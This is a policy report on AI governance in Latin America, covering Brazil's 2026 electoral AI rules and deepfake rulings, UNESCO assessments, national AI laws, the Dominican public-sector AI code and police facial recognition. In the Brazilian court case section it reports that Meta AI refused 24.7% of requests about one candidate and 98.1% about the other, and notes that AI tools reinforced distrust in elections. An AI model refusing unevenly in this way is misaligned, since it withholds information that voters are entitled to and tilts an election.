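An official denial can introduce a rumour to people who had never heard it. If 5,000 people have seen a false claim and a minister with two million followers denies it, most people who see the denial will not have seen the claim before. *Artificial intelligence and disinformation* (2026), a set of conclusions from an international summit that the Inter-American Press Association (IAPA) helps to organise, notes that fact-checkers are reconsidering whether to put denials in headlines, because doing so can amplify falsehoods.

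Publicly denying a false claim can backfire, but this danger is easy to exaggerate. Ullrich Ecker and colleagues generally found no evidence that correcting an unfamiliar claim makes people more likely to believe it. Most people who read a clear denial believe the denial. The larger problems are that many read only the headline, some distrust the government, and a minister's reaction turns a minor post into news.

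In experiments in Brazil, Carey and colleagues found that corrections about the Zika epidemic failed to reduce the false beliefs they targeted and weakened some of participants' accurate beliefs about the disease. Corrections about yellow fever, a more familiar disease, worked better. People may have generalised from "this claim about Zika is wrong" to "what I have heard about Zika is wrong". An agency that corrects a false claim about a new voting procedure should therefore also restate what is true about the procedure.

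When a rumour is still small, the duty officer should prepare a statement and hold it. Staff can answer questions and brief local journalists without publishing anything nationally. Once the claim has spread or threatens immediate harm, staying silent does more harm than drawing attention to it. The agency should then lead with the true fact, mention the false claim once, and not reproduce the fake itself. It should publish first where the rumour is circulating. Where trust in government is low, a fact-checker or a local doctor may be better placed than the minister to deliver the correction.

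### Brazil's electoral rules in 2026

Brazil has tested legal responses on a larger scale than anyone else in the region. Its Superior Electoral Court (TSE) introduced AI labels and a ban on campaign deepfakes for the 2024 municipal elections, and tightened the rules in March 2026. Mann (2026), in *Brazil's Electoral Court Tightens Internet and AI Rules for 2026 Vote*, gives an English summary. The main provisions added or kept in TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) are:

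- Whoever is responsible for campaign advertising must disclose clearly that AI made or altered it, and which technology they used.
- From 72 hours before the end of voting until 24 hours after it, nobody may publish or repost new AI content that uses a candidate's or public figure's image or voice, even with a label.
- Platforms must remove content that breaks these rules, on their own initiative or by court order, and must also remove copies once they know of a court decision.
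- If a complainant would find it too hard to prove digital manipulation, a judge can require the other side to show how it used AI and that the information is true.
- AI services may not rank or recommend candidates, even when a user asks.
- Platforms must prepare plans for complying with the rules.

*Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections* (Richter, 2026) reported that the judges unanimously approved the ban around voting day. The ban covers only new content, so a fake from the previous week can stay online if nothing else prohibits it. It also covers only candidates and public figures, so invented "voters" like those on TikTok fall outside this ban. Consensual private messages are exempt from the rules on campaign advertising, although WhatsApp is a major channel for falsehoods.

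Platforms must also remove false or technically unproven claims that discredit the voting system, without waiting for a judge. They have to give the user reasons and a chance to appeal, and the user can ask a court to restore the post. This is quick, but "technically unproven" is broad and could include a voter's report of a real fault in a machine if the voter has no technical proof on the day. Accounts have more protection than posts. According to the federal prosecution service (MPF), platforms may delete a profile without a court order only if it is fake or automated. *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet* (Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues, 2026), a technical note from three civil society organisations, describes the resolution as a mixture of important advances and problematic points.

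The court had to define "deepfake" mid-campaign. In July, Flávio Bolsonaro's party played an AI-generated video at a convention. It showed his father, the imprisoned former president Jair Bolsonaro, endorsing his candidacy. Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026) reported that more than 50 other cases could depend on the ruling, including some about faked endorsements and nonexistent opinion polls.

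On 1 September the judges declined by four votes to three to act against the video. *Brazil’s electoral court sets new standards for AI deepfakes* (Savarese, 2026) reports that they declined because the video was made for a private event before the candidacy was official. The judges also set a general test, described in *TSE define condições para conteúdo de IA ser considerado deepfake* (Meio News, 2026). Content is a deepfake only if it is realistic enough to pass for a genuine recording and is intended to create, reproduce or alter the image, voice or statements of a person, whether alive, dead or fictitious. By five votes to two, the judges added that the ban applies only to campaign advertising.

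The test sensibly allows cartoons and obvious satire. But a convincing fake endorsement can escape the ban because of where a party first showed it, even though the clip looks the same to a voter who later sees it online. The timing was also poor, since the first round was on 4 October.

By 21 October the court had registered 804 technology-related cases about the presidential race, compared with 325 in 2022 and 388 in 2018, according to Meio News' *TSE bate recorde com 804 ações na reta final do 2º turno* (2026). Correio do Povo's *Decisões sobre deepfakes na Justiça Eleitoral crescem 356% em 2026* (2026) reported a similar trend in deepfake rulings, with 403 since 2020. These numbers are hard to interpret because they could reflect more fakes, clearer grounds for complaint, or two campaigns using the court to fight each other.

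Most of the posts in Lupa's count had no label, which suggests that compliance with the labelling rule was patchy. However, the rule applies only to campaign advertising, so some of those posts may not have needed a label. Going by the figures in The Rio Times, about 650 posts were labelled, but nobody knows how many would have been labelled without the rule.

A case against Facebook's Brazilian company provides the most detailed evidence on platforms. An electoral coalition complained that the company was selectively restricting its content and neglecting its duties on AI. The full court endorsed 17 urgent orders that applied until the end of the runoff. In TSE's *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000* (2026), the judge in charge, Marco Aurélio Bellizze, found that the company had checked the labels on 1,204 posts, as ordered, but had not proved that it had fixed its labelling system.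 The company's own data showed that, before corrections, its chatbot, Meta AI, had refused 24.7% of requests about one candidate and 98.1% about the other.

Bellizze set a fine of R$7.5 million for late and incomplete compliance and a lack of transparency, but found no proof that the company had meant to favour a candidate. It is unclear whether the full court agreed. The company's consolidated report arrived after the runoff, too late to help voters. The unequal refusals also show a problem with telling chatbots to stay out of politics, because if the filter works for one candidate but not the other, the chatbot ends up favouring one of them.

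A chatbot that refuses to recommend candidates can still give unreliable answers to other questions. Mori (2026) reports in *Plataformas de IA generativa têm reforçado desconfiança no sistema eleitoral, diz estudo* that InternetLab, a Brazilian research centre, found that AI tools had reinforced distrust in the electoral system when responding to requests about the 2026 election.

The heaviest penalties take the longest to impose. TSE (2026), a separate resolution on electoral offences, classes unlawful AI content as misuse of the media and, in some circumstances, abuse of power. Politicians can lose their office over a finding of abuse, but lawyers for the campaigns told Meio News they expected judgments in the 12 pending investigations into possible abuse nearer to the 2030 election.

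Brazil's rules probably led to more disclosure and gave victims somewhere to complain, but they didn't stop AI fakes from circulating widely. Few countries in the region have an electoral court with comparable powers, and a small country could not easily fine a global platform. Three other parts of the Brazilian system are easier to copy, and a country could adopt them without new powers to remove speech. The resolution allows courts to make agreements with universities for forensic help. Before the campaign, TSE (2026) announced agreements that divided responsibilities between platforms and the court. In August, TSE (2026) announced an advisory council on disinformation and AI with specialists from ten fields.

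### Sharing alerts and learning from incidents

A fake that works in one country can appear in another with a different candidate's face. The summit conclusions that IAPA published recommend cross-border alliances to share early warnings. The playbook can support this with a one-page alert that gives the claim in its original language, a translation, the evidence, the two verdicts on origin and truth, and the time of the last update. The alert should also include a perceptual hash, a short code computed from an image or video that stays similar after resizing or compression. Fact-checkers in other countries can use the hash to find copies without being sent the fake.

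Alerts, like the expert group's findings, should not include lists of accounts. The receiving country should recheck the claim before acting, because a statement that is false in Peru may be true in Ecuador, where the voting date or health rules differ. A wrong alert that 20 governments repeat would be worse than the original rumour.

Each agency should publish a short review within about 30 days. It should record when the first report arrived, when checkers reached a verdict, how far the claim had spread before and after the response, and whether the verdict was right. The review should also cover false alarms and decisions not to respond, so that the agency doesn't learn only from the cases in which it acted. Brazil has a useful model for the legal side. In July 2026, TSE (2026) announced a public repository of its rulings on electoral disinformation so that judges, candidates and critics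 can compare decisions.

The drafters could test the playbook before a real incident by giving officials in three or four countries a mock piece of disinformation and a few hours to respond. Mexico elects its lower house in June 2027, about when the roadmap's 12 months are likely to end, and Argentina and Guatemala also vote that year. A draft would have to be ready by about March to help in the first of these elections.

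## Turning the commitments into national rules

Brazil's electoral court could fine a platform in 2026 because Brazilian law gives it that power. Other governments that want their Santo Domingo commitments enforced also need domestic rules. They can start with UNESCO's readiness assessment to identify which rules and institutions the country lacks. Later, an agency can use UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment to examine a single AI system before using it. Between these steps, politicians have to choose a kind of rule and get it adopted, which UNESCO can't do for them.

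### Diagnosing a country

The readiness assessment is a questionnaire about a whole country, with both numerical and descriptive questions. Guridi (2024), in *Estado del Ecosistema de IA en República Dominicana*, reports the results for the Dominican Republic under five dimensions:

- legal: rules on AI, privacy, cybersecurity and the environment, and the state's capacity to enforce them
- social and cultural: among other things, policies on AI in health and on its environmental effects
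- scientific and educational: research spending, publications and university courses
- economic: demand for AI skills, and how much companies use and spend on AI
- technical: internet access, computing, technical standards and the quality of official statistics

UNESCO expects independent consultants or a research organisation to do the work, with support from a national team that includes several interested groups. In the Dominican Republic, UNESCO consultant José Guridi did it with OGTIC and support from CAF. The consultant drafting the national AI strategy supplied the legal information, and Guridi researched the other dimensions. Guridi then filled in the questionnaire, marked the answers that were missing or needed confirmation, and sent it to OGTIC with a deadline. After OGTIC corrected and added to the answers, Guridi compared the results with the draft strategy and wrote 14 recommendations.

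This procedure gives a government a lot of influence over its own assessment. OGTIC led the study, and the report includes some projects that the government was only planning. The findings are still fairly frank. The country had no binding rules on AI, and the government did not tell citizens when it used AI to provide public services.

Chile's assessment involved more consultation. The consultancy Foresight drafted the country report and worked with a steering committee and the science ministry, according to the acknowledgements in UNESCO's *Chile Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report*. Foresight Consulting (2024) describes three stages: a diagnosis, a roadmap drawn up with many interested groups, and policy recommendations. The report includes concerns raised in a national consultation in 2023, and the work took about a year. Guridi founded Foresight and worked on both countries'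 assessments. Using the same specialists makes reports easier to compare, but different countries are also more likely to get similar advice.

The assessment ends in a public report, not a ranking. Guridi recommends that the government start a debate on whether the country needs a specific AI law, based on local conditions instead of importing the European Union's debate. Guridi also recommends updating the rules on data protection, cybersecurity, public purchasing and fair procedure, with priority for purchasing because a government can change what it buys faster than it can pass strict regulation. The draft strategy already included a code of ethics, but Guridi warned that the code would need control mechanisms to be more than a declaration.

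These reports go out of date quickly. Guridi calls the assessment a snapshot and suggests applying the method again, which no government in the region is known to have done. Asking the same questions again would be a good way to measure progress under the roadmap, since it would show which gaps had closed.

Chile was the first country in the world to complete the assessment, and the Dominican report followed in 2024. UNESCO has also published reports on Mexico and Brazil. A reliable list of the rest is hard to find, partly because sources use different criteria. Muñoz's November 2024 count covers places that had applied the method. An undated page on indicelatam.cl, the website of the ILIA index, gives a figure of 14 Latin American countries "working with" it, from before the reports on Uruguay, Cuba and the Dominican Republic appeared. The number of public reports is the safer measure, because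 a country can work with the method for a long time without publishing anything. The region is still well short of the full coverage that ministers in Montevideo wanted.

### Assessing a single system

UNESCO published the Ethical Impact Assessment in 2023, mainly for officials who buy AI systems, although developers can use it too. In the first of its two parts, the project team describes what the system is for, whom it affects, who is responsible for it and which groups to consult. The team also has to ask whether the agency needs AI or could use a simpler method. In the second part, the team goes through the principles of the UNESCO Recommendation one at a time. For each, it records the safeguards in place and then the likely benefits and harms, including how serious the harms are and who would bear them.

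Suppose a ministry wants software to flag suspicious applications for a cash benefit. It tests the software on 100,000 valid applications, of which 80,000 are urban and 20,000 rural:

| | Valid applications | Wrongly flagged | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 80,000 | 1,600 | 2% |
| Rural | 20,000 | 1,600 | 8% |
| Total | 100,000 | 3,200 | 3.2% |

The overall error rate looks tolerable, but rural applicants are four times as likely as urban ones to be wrongly flagged. The fairness questions should reveal this, and the human oversight questions should prompt the team to ask how applicants can appeal. If they can appeal only online, many won't be able to. In a 2022 survey, 49.2% of urban households and 30.6% of rural ones in the Dominican Republic had internet access. The ministry could retrain the software, have staff check every flag, accept appeals on paper or drop the project.

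The result of the assessment depends heavily on who completes it and when. A team that has already signed a contract has an incentive to find the risks acceptable, so the ministry should do the assessment before it buys anything, and someone outside the project should have the power to reject the system. A national rule can give them that power, unlike UNESCO's tool, which is voluntary.

### Choosing a kind of rule

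Governments have four main options: a general AI law, rules for one sector, a code for the public sector, or a strategy without legal force. The table gives an example of each and the latest stage known with confidence. Legislators may have voted on the Brazilian and Chilean bills since then, so a focal point should check their status before reporting them as pending.

| Kind of rule | Example | Latest confirmed stage |
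|---|---|---|
| General AI law | Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 | The Senate passed it in December 2024; it was in the Chamber of Deputies at the end of 2025 |
| General AI law | Chile's AI bill | The Chamber of Deputies passed it in October 2025 and sent it to the Senate |
| General AI law | Peru's Law 31814 | In force; the government approved detailed regulations in September 2025 |
| General AI law | El Salvador's Decree 234 | The legislature adopted it in early 2025 |
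| Sector rules | Rules for AI in Brazil's courts | The National Council of Justice adopted them in March 2025 |
| Public-sector code | The Dominican Republic's Decree 787-26 | The president issued it in November 2026 |
| Strategy | Peru's national AI strategy for 2026–2030 | The government adopted it in 2026 |

A general law is the only option that covers most private companies. Brazil's AI bill, as passed by the Senate, places the strictest duties on the riskiest systems, lets people ask for an explanation and human review of decisions that affect them, and allows fines of up to R$50 million per violation or 2% of turnover. Chile's government also proposed a bill based on risk, with four levels: unacceptable, high, limited and no evident risk. UNESCO reported in 2024 that the Chilean bill combined this approach with self-regulation, and that its principles were in line with the UNESCO Recommendation.

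Detailed AI laws take years to pass, and the technology may change in the meantime. Brazil's bill, for example, dates from May 2023. Peru avoided this delay by passing a short law that year, mostly principles and goals for promoting AI, and leaving the details to the government. The government's 2025 regulations specified banned and high-risk uses and set deadlines that differ by sector. This was quicker than negotiating everything in Congress, but a later government can weaken regulations more easily than a law.

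El Salvador's AI law, *Decreto N.° 234* (Asamblea Legislativa de El Salvador, 2025), is mainly intended to attract developers, partly by limiting their liability when other people misuse their systems. Its recitals begin with the state's constitutional duty to promote economic development and productivity, and it creates a national AI agency. This law and Brazil's bill would count equally in a regional survey of general AI laws, although a person harmed by an AI system would probably get more help from the Brazilian text.

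Sector rules are narrower but come from people who know the work. Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees the administration of the courts, could write rules about drafting judgments without defining AI for banks and hospitals. The country's electoral rules on AI are another example. But a sector without an active regulator has no rules. Recruitment software, for instance, may concern both a labour ministry and a data protection authority, and neither may deal with it.

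In many countries, the president can adopt a code for the public sector by decree alone. Such a code covers some of the most serious uses, such as policing and welfare, and it can affect companies indirectly by setting conditions for selling to the state. But it doesn't help people rejected by private lenders.

Peru's new strategy is meant to coordinate public bodies' work on AI and to strengthen skills, use and oversight. A strategy can direct money and staff, which a law often fails to do, but citizens usually can't sue a ministry for missing a target. Strategies are also easy to abandon. Guridi advised the Dominican government to seek support across parties because new governments elsewhere in the region had scrapped their predecessors' policies.

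For a country with few specialists, the best first step is probably a binding public-sector code with strict purchasing conditions. Officials learn to assess systems they already control, which helps them draft a general law later. Larger countries with capable regulators have less reason to delay a general law. Copying a foreign law is risky if nobody can enforce it. A law modelled on the European Union's requires trained regulators and technical laboratories, which many countries in the region don't have.

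### The Dominican code of ethics

The clearest example since the summit is the host government's code of ethics for public-sector AI. Vice President Raquel Peña promised that the government would approve it within days, according to Ensegundos.do's *RD dará paso histórico* (2026). President Luis Abinader approved the code through Decree 787-26 on 2 November, 130 days after the summit opened.

OGTIC drafted the code with DIGEIG, the government's ethics office. The Open Government Partnership, an international organisation of governments and civil society groups, gave technical support. By the time of the summit, more than 100 organisations from government, business, universities and civil society had taken part.

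The code binds the central and decentralised administration, including public companies. In Acento's *IA en el Estado*, Felicia Santana explains that it covers writing assistants and analysis tools when officials use them in public functions or to prepare administrative decisions. The code therefore applies to an official who drafts a ruling with a chatbot.

The code gives people three new rights when the state refuses them a benefit. The agency must disclose that AI supported the decision, explain the decision and offer a review by a human official. According to Santana, the explanation must use non-technical language, identify the data or criterion that decided the case and describe how to challenge it. This closes a gap identified in the readiness assessment, which found that the government didn't tell citizens about its use of AI.

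Dominican Republic Post's *Gobierno aprueba el Código de Ética de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026) gives the fullest account of what else agencies must do before they start using a system. Any system that affects access to rights, social benefits or the state's power to impose penalties counts as high-impact. The agency must assess its effects on ethics and rights, and the supervisory body must approve the system before it goes into use. UNESCO's voluntary tool lacks this outside check. It isn't clear whether agencies will use UNESCO's questions or a Dominican form for the assessment.

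The decree also bans some uses outright:

- general social scoring of citizens
- mass biometric identification in public places without a court order
- predicting who will commit crimes from biases about where people live or their social and economic position
- automated criminal sentences
- autonomous weapons

Diario Libre's *Gobierno prohíbe usar inteligencia artificial para clasificar ciudadanos y manipular opiniones* (2026) adds the manipulation of citizens' political opinions to the list of bans, which connects the code to the roadmap's work on disinformation. Some bans are narrower than they sound. Police can still use mass facial recognition with a court order, and a system that predicts crime from other data may be legal. The ban on automated sentences could have little effect because the code applies only to the public administration, which does not include judges.

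Suppliers have to guarantee cybersecurity, traceable results and national control of Dominican data. Agencies should avoid "black box" systems that the state can't audit. This approach follows Guridi's advice to use public purchasing but may conflict with the code's broad scope. Officials probably use commercial chatbots whose makers won't let a foreign government inspect the model. OGTIC will have to decide whether a contract, test results and usage records are enough, or whether officials must stop using these products. If it demands full access, many officials may keep using them without telling anyone.

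*Gobierno establece controles al uso de inteligencia artificial en instituciones públicas* (Peguero, 2026) reports that DIGEIG supervises the code and receives complaints, while OGTIC gives technical help. A new National Council for Ethics in AI, with members from government, universities and civil society, will only advise and coordinate. Public bodies have 180 calendar days from the decree's publication to adapt their procedures, register the AI systems they use and name the officials responsible. If the government published the decree on the day it was issued, the deadline is 1 May 2027, about eight weeks before the roadmap's 12 months are likely to end.

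Enforcement is the main weakness. An OECD review found the system for punishing officials' misconduct "virtually non-functional in practice", according to DR1, a Dominican news site. It lacked clear guidelines for investigations and a digital system for managing them. DIGEIG could receive well-founded complaints about AI and still be unable to get anyone disciplined. The most detailed press accounts of the decree mention no fines or other penalties.

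The supervisory body could also be short of staff. If 200 public bodies each had two high-impact systems and each review took five working days, the reviews would take 2,000 working days, or almost nine people working for a year. These numbers are invented, but DIGEIG needs real ones soon. An overworked office will either approve systems without reading the assessments or delay useful systems, and agencies will then try to avoid the high-impact label.

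A future president can also change the code with another decree, and the code can't replace an update of the country's data protection law, which only Congress can pass. The 2023 national strategy envisaged compensation for people harmed by AI systems, but press accounts of the code mention explanations, reviews and complaints, not compensation.

Even so, the code goes further than anything governments are known to have agreed in Santo Domingo. Other countries could copy its three rights and its approval step without copying the rest. OGTIC could help them by publishing the register of AI systems, the assessment form and a few completed assessments, with sensitive details removed.

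### What Burbano's test would count

UNESCO's Gisselle Burbano, speaking to SciDev.Net, proposed judging the commitments by how many countries turn them into "concrete public policies that improve AI governance". This test focuses on what governments do at home, but it is hard to apply as it stands.

The first difficulty is deciding what counts as a policy. The Dominican decree clearly does, since it creates duties and assigns someone to supervise them. Peru's strategy probably does too, although it gives citizens no new rights. A bill that has passed one chamber shouldn't count yet. Otherwise a government could earn credit year after year for a bill that never becomes law.

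"Improve" is harder still to judge. El Salvador's law created an agency that could supervise AI, which is an improvement of a kind, but it also reduced some developers' liability. UNESCO depends on governments' cooperation, so its staff will be reluctant to tell a member government that its new law made things worse. Outside researchers could make that judgement more freely.

The test also depends on how many governments approved the declaration, and there is no public list of them. Six countries with new policies would be a good result out of ten but a modest one out of 20. A count also treats all countries equally, even though a binding law in Brazil would protect over 200 million people and a code in a small island state might cover a few thousand officials. The code might still be much harder to achieve with the staff available.

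The Working Group could avoid most of these problems by publishing a short entry for each country instead of a total. Each entry would give the rule's legal force, the date it took effect, the commitment it carries out and the agency in charge, with a link to the text. It should also show whether anyone has used the rule. For the Dominican Republic, it would give the number of registered systems, completed assessments and requests for human review. A year without requests would more likely mean that people don't know about their right to review than that agencies are making good decisions.

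### Many of these rules came first

Even a perfect count of the policies would not show that the roadmap caused them. Brazil's bill and Peru's law predate the first summit, held in Santiago in October 2023. Chile's government introduced its bill in May 2024, after that summit but five months before the first roadmap. Only El Salvador's law came after that roadmap, and its emphasis on attracting developers doesn't suggest that the roadmap inspired it.

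The Dominican government had planned a code of ethics before it announced one at the June summit. Its national AI strategy, launched on 11 October 2023, 12 days before ministers met in Santiago, already included a code with mechanisms for oversight and redress. The summit may have made the code more urgent, since the government would have been embarrassed to drop a decree it had promised in front of about 20 delegations. But the code took another four months, so the effect can't have been very strong.

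The evidence for UNESCO's influence on national policy is stronger than the evidence for the roadmap's. The Dominican government prepared its strategy while UNESCO and CAF supported the readiness assessment, and it used the results. Chile's science minister, Aisén Etcheverry, said the updated national AI policy specifically incorporated the results of Chile's assessment. Both cases are evidence that UNESCO's advice can reach national policy. Because they came before the first roadmap, they are also a reason for caution about crediting the summits with the same changes.

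Comparing participants with other countries gives limited evidence of the roadmap's effect. In a hypothetical example, eight of 20 participating countries (40%) adopt an AI policy by June 2027, as do four of the 13 sovereign states in the region that did not take part (31%). At the non-participants' rate, about six of the 20 would have adopted a policy anyway, so the roadmap might explain the other two. Even that is doubtful, because governments that send a minister to a summit on AI ethics were probably more interested in regulating AI to begin with.

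Plenty of work on AI rules also happens outside the process. Costa Rica isn't on the OECD's list of countries at the Montevideo summit, but one of its legislative committees approved a new text of a general AI bill in October 2025. The first article of the bill, Asamblea Legislativa de Costa Rica's *Ley para la implementación de sistemas de inteligencia artificial (IA)* (2025), would make the law compulsory throughout the country. Legislators have many reasons to act on AI, including European law, scandals at home and pressure from companies that want clear rules.

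Tracing how individual rules came about is more promising than comparing totals. Researchers can check whether a draft changed after a summit, whether it uses a roadmap product and whether the officials who wrote it attended the Working Group. They can also ask those officials what they would have done without the summits and the roadmap, although people who attend a summit tend to say it was useful. The best evidence would be a provision that appeared in a roadmap guide before any national draft and was later included in a national rule. Focal points could make this research much easier by keeping dated drafts.

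A roadmap can also matter without initiating a policy. It might speed up a bill, improve one clause, or give a junior official an argument to use against a reluctant finance ministry. A count of new policies would miss these effects.

### What research shows about non-binding agreements

Research on other subjects suggests that non-binding agreements can change national policy, though usually with help from other measures. In 1987, ministers from the countries around the North Sea made a political commitment to roughly halve the amount of nutrients and hazardous substances reaching the sea by 1995. David Victor, Kal Raustiala and Eugene Skolnikoff, who included the case in a 1998 collection of studies on environmental agreements, found that non-binding commitments were sometimes more ambitious than binding ones and changed behaviour more, because governments were willing to promise things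 they weren't yet sure how to deliver. Countries later met the target for phosphorus much more often than the one for nitrogen, which would have required bigger changes in farming. European Union law also made some of the commitments binding, so the 1987 agreement was only partly responsible for the results.

The Bologna Process in European higher education is closer in form to the AI summits. In 1999, ministers from 29 countries signed a non-binding declaration on making university degrees comparable. They met every two or three years, a follow-up group worked between meetings, and public reports tracked each country's progress. Most participants adopted a common structure of bachelor's and master's degrees. Eva Maria Vögtle, Christoph Knill and Michael Dobbins concluded in 2011 that the process had made national policies more alike. But many governments already wanted to reform their universities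 and used Bologna to justify it, and universities had a practical interest in other countries recognising their degrees. A government that adopts a code of AI ethics gets no evident equivalent reward.

Publishing comparisons between countries can itself put pressure on governments. Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons studied the United States government's yearly report on human trafficking, which grades other countries. In 2015 they found that countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime once the report covered them, and that poor grades added to the pressure. Unlike the Working Group, the United States can also withhold some aid from countries with the worst grade. Still, ministers tend to dislike appearing at the bottom of a public table, even when there is no other penalty.

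Sceptics argue that governments mostly promise what they were going to do anyway. In 1996, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that a high rate of compliance with an international agreement may only mean that the agreement demanded little. This objection is particularly relevant to the AI declarations because their wording is vague.

It is hard to tell whether a promise changes what governments do, even when the promise is binding and the data are good. Members of the International Monetary Fund can accept a duty not to restrict certain international payments, and Simmons found that those that accepted it restricted payments less. In 2005, Jana von Stein attributed most of the difference to the kind of government that accepts such a duty. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied by comparing similar countries and still found an effect. These studies used decades of records on a single,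 well-defined policy, whereas the AI summits began in 2023 and cover subjects ranging from police software to online courses.

The North Sea and Bologna examples suggest that the Santo Domingo Declaration is most likely to help governments that already want to act, and that it needs regular meetings and published results to help them. The summits have been late and the Working Group's reviews are hard to find, so the process lacks much of what made those agreements work. Country reports would be the easiest part to add. Each focal point could write two pages a year, and the Dominican Republic could go first by reporting on its decree.

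## Training people and protecting those most at risk

The Dominican code of ethics requires agencies to assess high-impact AI systems, which they can do only if some of their officials know how. The training promised in the 2026–2027 roadmap could help. The only product named so far for vulnerable groups is an open online course on gender and AI.

### The course on gender

The OECD says the course teaches "gender-mainstreaming competencies". Gender mainstreaming means working out how a policy would affect women and men before adopting it, and checking again at each later stage. The main audience is probably officials who write or run public policies, but an open course can also admit students, journalists and developers who sell to governments.

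Governments have already made promises that require these skills. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) has a policy area on gender, under which states should include a gender action plan in their digital policies. Several countries in the region mention gender equity in their AI strategies. However, none of them is among the leaders in the share of women who publish AI research, according to ILIA's *Latin American Index of Artificial Intelligence 2025* (2025). This is a harsh test of recent strategies, because who publishes today depends partly on who studied computing 15 years ago.

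The course team can draw on two guides in Spanish. *Inteligencia Artificial con perspectiva de género* (2025), from Colombia's national planning department (DNP), covers how to detect, prevent and reduce gender bias in AI. *Guía de medidas para implementar las recomendaciones sobre políticas transformadoras* (2025) comes from GPAI, an international partnership on AI. CLAD's *Gobierno del futuro*, a CAF-backed open course for civil servants, is a model for the format and combines AI and data analysis with policy design.

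UNESCO has tried a smaller format. Digital Watch's *Ecuador and Latin America expand skills in ethical AI with UNESCO training* describes a 20-hour, partly online course for telecoms and electoral officials, and a plan to train 60 officials in Ecuador and Chile. An open course can enrol thousands, but few are likely to finish. Justin Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente found that only about 3% of participants completed Harvard and MIT's open courses in 2017–18, compared with 46% of those who paid for a verified certificate. At 3%, 5,000 enrolments would produce 150 graduates, an average of seven or eight per country across 20 countries.

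Someone could follow the material and pass the course's tests but still be unable to find bias in a real system, or work for an agency that would not let them act on it. Edward Chang and colleagues tested a one-hour online diversity course on about 3,000 employees of a large company. It improved some attitudes but had little effect on behaviour. A longer course for policymakers may do better, especially if students have to analyse a system their own agency uses. Six months later, the organisers could ask whether the agency had changed a contract, a form or the system itself.

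### Gender mainstreaming in a welfare programme

Suppose a ministry uses an algorithm to select households for a monthly payment. The algorithm estimates each household's income from official records, and the ministry pays those with the lowest estimates.

Officials would first ask whether the household is the right unit for measuring income. A woman who has left a violent partner may still be on his registration, so the algorithm would count his wage as hers. They would then check the data, because tax and payroll files contain little about people who do unpaid care or informal work, many of whom are women, and estimates of their income may be less accurate. Before launch, developers would compare how many eligible women and men the algorithm misses, and do the same for smaller groups such as rural indigenous women.

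Mainstreaming also covers decisions outside the software, such as who receives the money. Many programmes in the region pay mothers, which gives them an income of their own. But the conditions attached, such as clinic visits and meetings, can take up their time, as Maxine Molyneux argued about Mexico's Oportunidades programme in 2006. An algorithm could make equally few errors for women and men without reducing these demands on mothers' time.

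The course could use a case from Argentina. In 2018 the government of Salta province promoted software, developed with Microsoft, to predict which girls would become pregnant as teenagers. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires found near-copies of the training records in the test data, which inflated the reported accuracy. A gender analysis would have raised the more basic objection that the software scored girls and not the men and boys involved, and that a high score didn't guarantee a girl any help.

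### How police facial recognition harms a group

Brazilian police use facial recognition to find wanted people. In Minas Gerais, it has helped them arrest more than 2,500 people since 2025, according to Cândido (2026) in *Reconhecimento facial ajuda a prender mais de 2,5 mil pessoas com mandados*. The technology has spread quickly. CESeC/DPU's *Mapeando a Vigilância Biométrica* (2025), by a research centre on public security and the federal public defender's office, counted 337 active projects that could cover 81 million people. Nunes, in *Sistemas de IA no serviço público e em infraestruturas críticas*, gives 442 projects and 87 million people.

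Harm to a group can build up in five steps:

1. Police load photographs of wanted people into a list. If officers have stopped and charged Black people more often in the past, the list will contain more of them.
2. Authorities choose where to put cameras, and so whose faces the software scans.
3. The software turns each face into a set of numbers and compares it with the list. It sends an alert when the similarity passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more wanted people but also flags more innocent ones.
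4. Officers stop the person, often with little more to go on than the alert.
5. The person has to prove who they are, and may lose time, work or reputation even if the police let them go.

Suppose cameras scan the faces of 500,000 Black and 500,000 white people, none of them wanted by police. If the software wrongly matches one white person in 100,000 and one Black person in 10,000, it flags 5 white people and 50 Black people. Better software could make the error rates equal. But if police put the cameras where 80% of passers-by are Black, about 80% of the people wrongly flagged would still be Black.

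Brasil de Fato describes the fourth step at Bonsucesso station in Rio de Janeiro. Officers stopped a man named Natan and eventually showed him a photograph, apparently taken in a police station, of someone with a head wound. After a tense exchange, they accepted that he was not the man they wanted. When asked why they had gone straight to him, they pointed to a camera across the station.

#### Error and arrest figures

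In São Paulo's Smart Sampa programme, police wrongly took 211 people to a station between November 2024 and November 2025 and later released them. *Smart Sampa samba em seus erros* (Miguel, 2026) takes these figures from an investigation by Núcleo Jornalismo, which obtained the programme's own data. Of the 211 cases, 141 (about 67%) involved warrants that should no longer have been active, and 59 (about 28%) involved faults in face matching. The city counts more than 3,500 arrests of wanted people since July 2024, a longer period, so dividing the 211 cases by that total would understate the error rate.

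One of the 211 was a man whom police arrested at a health clinic on a 2018 warrant, although he was already serving his sentence outside prison. The software had identified him correctly, so a more accurate algorithm wouldn't have prevented the arrest. A judge noticed the mistake the next day, but the city had put the arrest on YouTube, where colleagues saw it while he was applying for a driving job. A court awarded him R$5,000. The state's lawyers blamed the national warrant database and argued that the officers had simply acted on the alert.

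The national figure looks worse. O Jacaré's *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (2025) cites the public defender's report with CESeC as finding that more than half of police stops prompted by facial recognition involved the wrong person. Both figures can be right, because São Paulo's 211 cases include only people taken to a station, so a stop like Natan's would not appear.

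The best-known figure on race, that about 90% of people arrested through facial recognition in Brazil were Black, appears to come from CESeC's monitoring in 2019. Over 90% of the 184 known arrests that year were of Black people, according to Rápido no Ar's *Reconhecimento facial está presente em todos os estados do Brasil*. Bonde's *Levantamento aponta que 90% dos presos por reconhecimento facial são negros* (2026) still reported the figure in November 2026. CESeC identified 509 facial recognition arrests from 2019 to 2022 and believes the true number was much higher.

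Black people make up about 56% of Brazil's population, roughly 70% of its prisoners, and about 80% of the population of Bahia, where many of the early arrests took place. A share of 90% is higher than all three. It measures the combined effect of the list, the cameras and the software. It doesn't measure error, since many of those arrests may have been of the right person.

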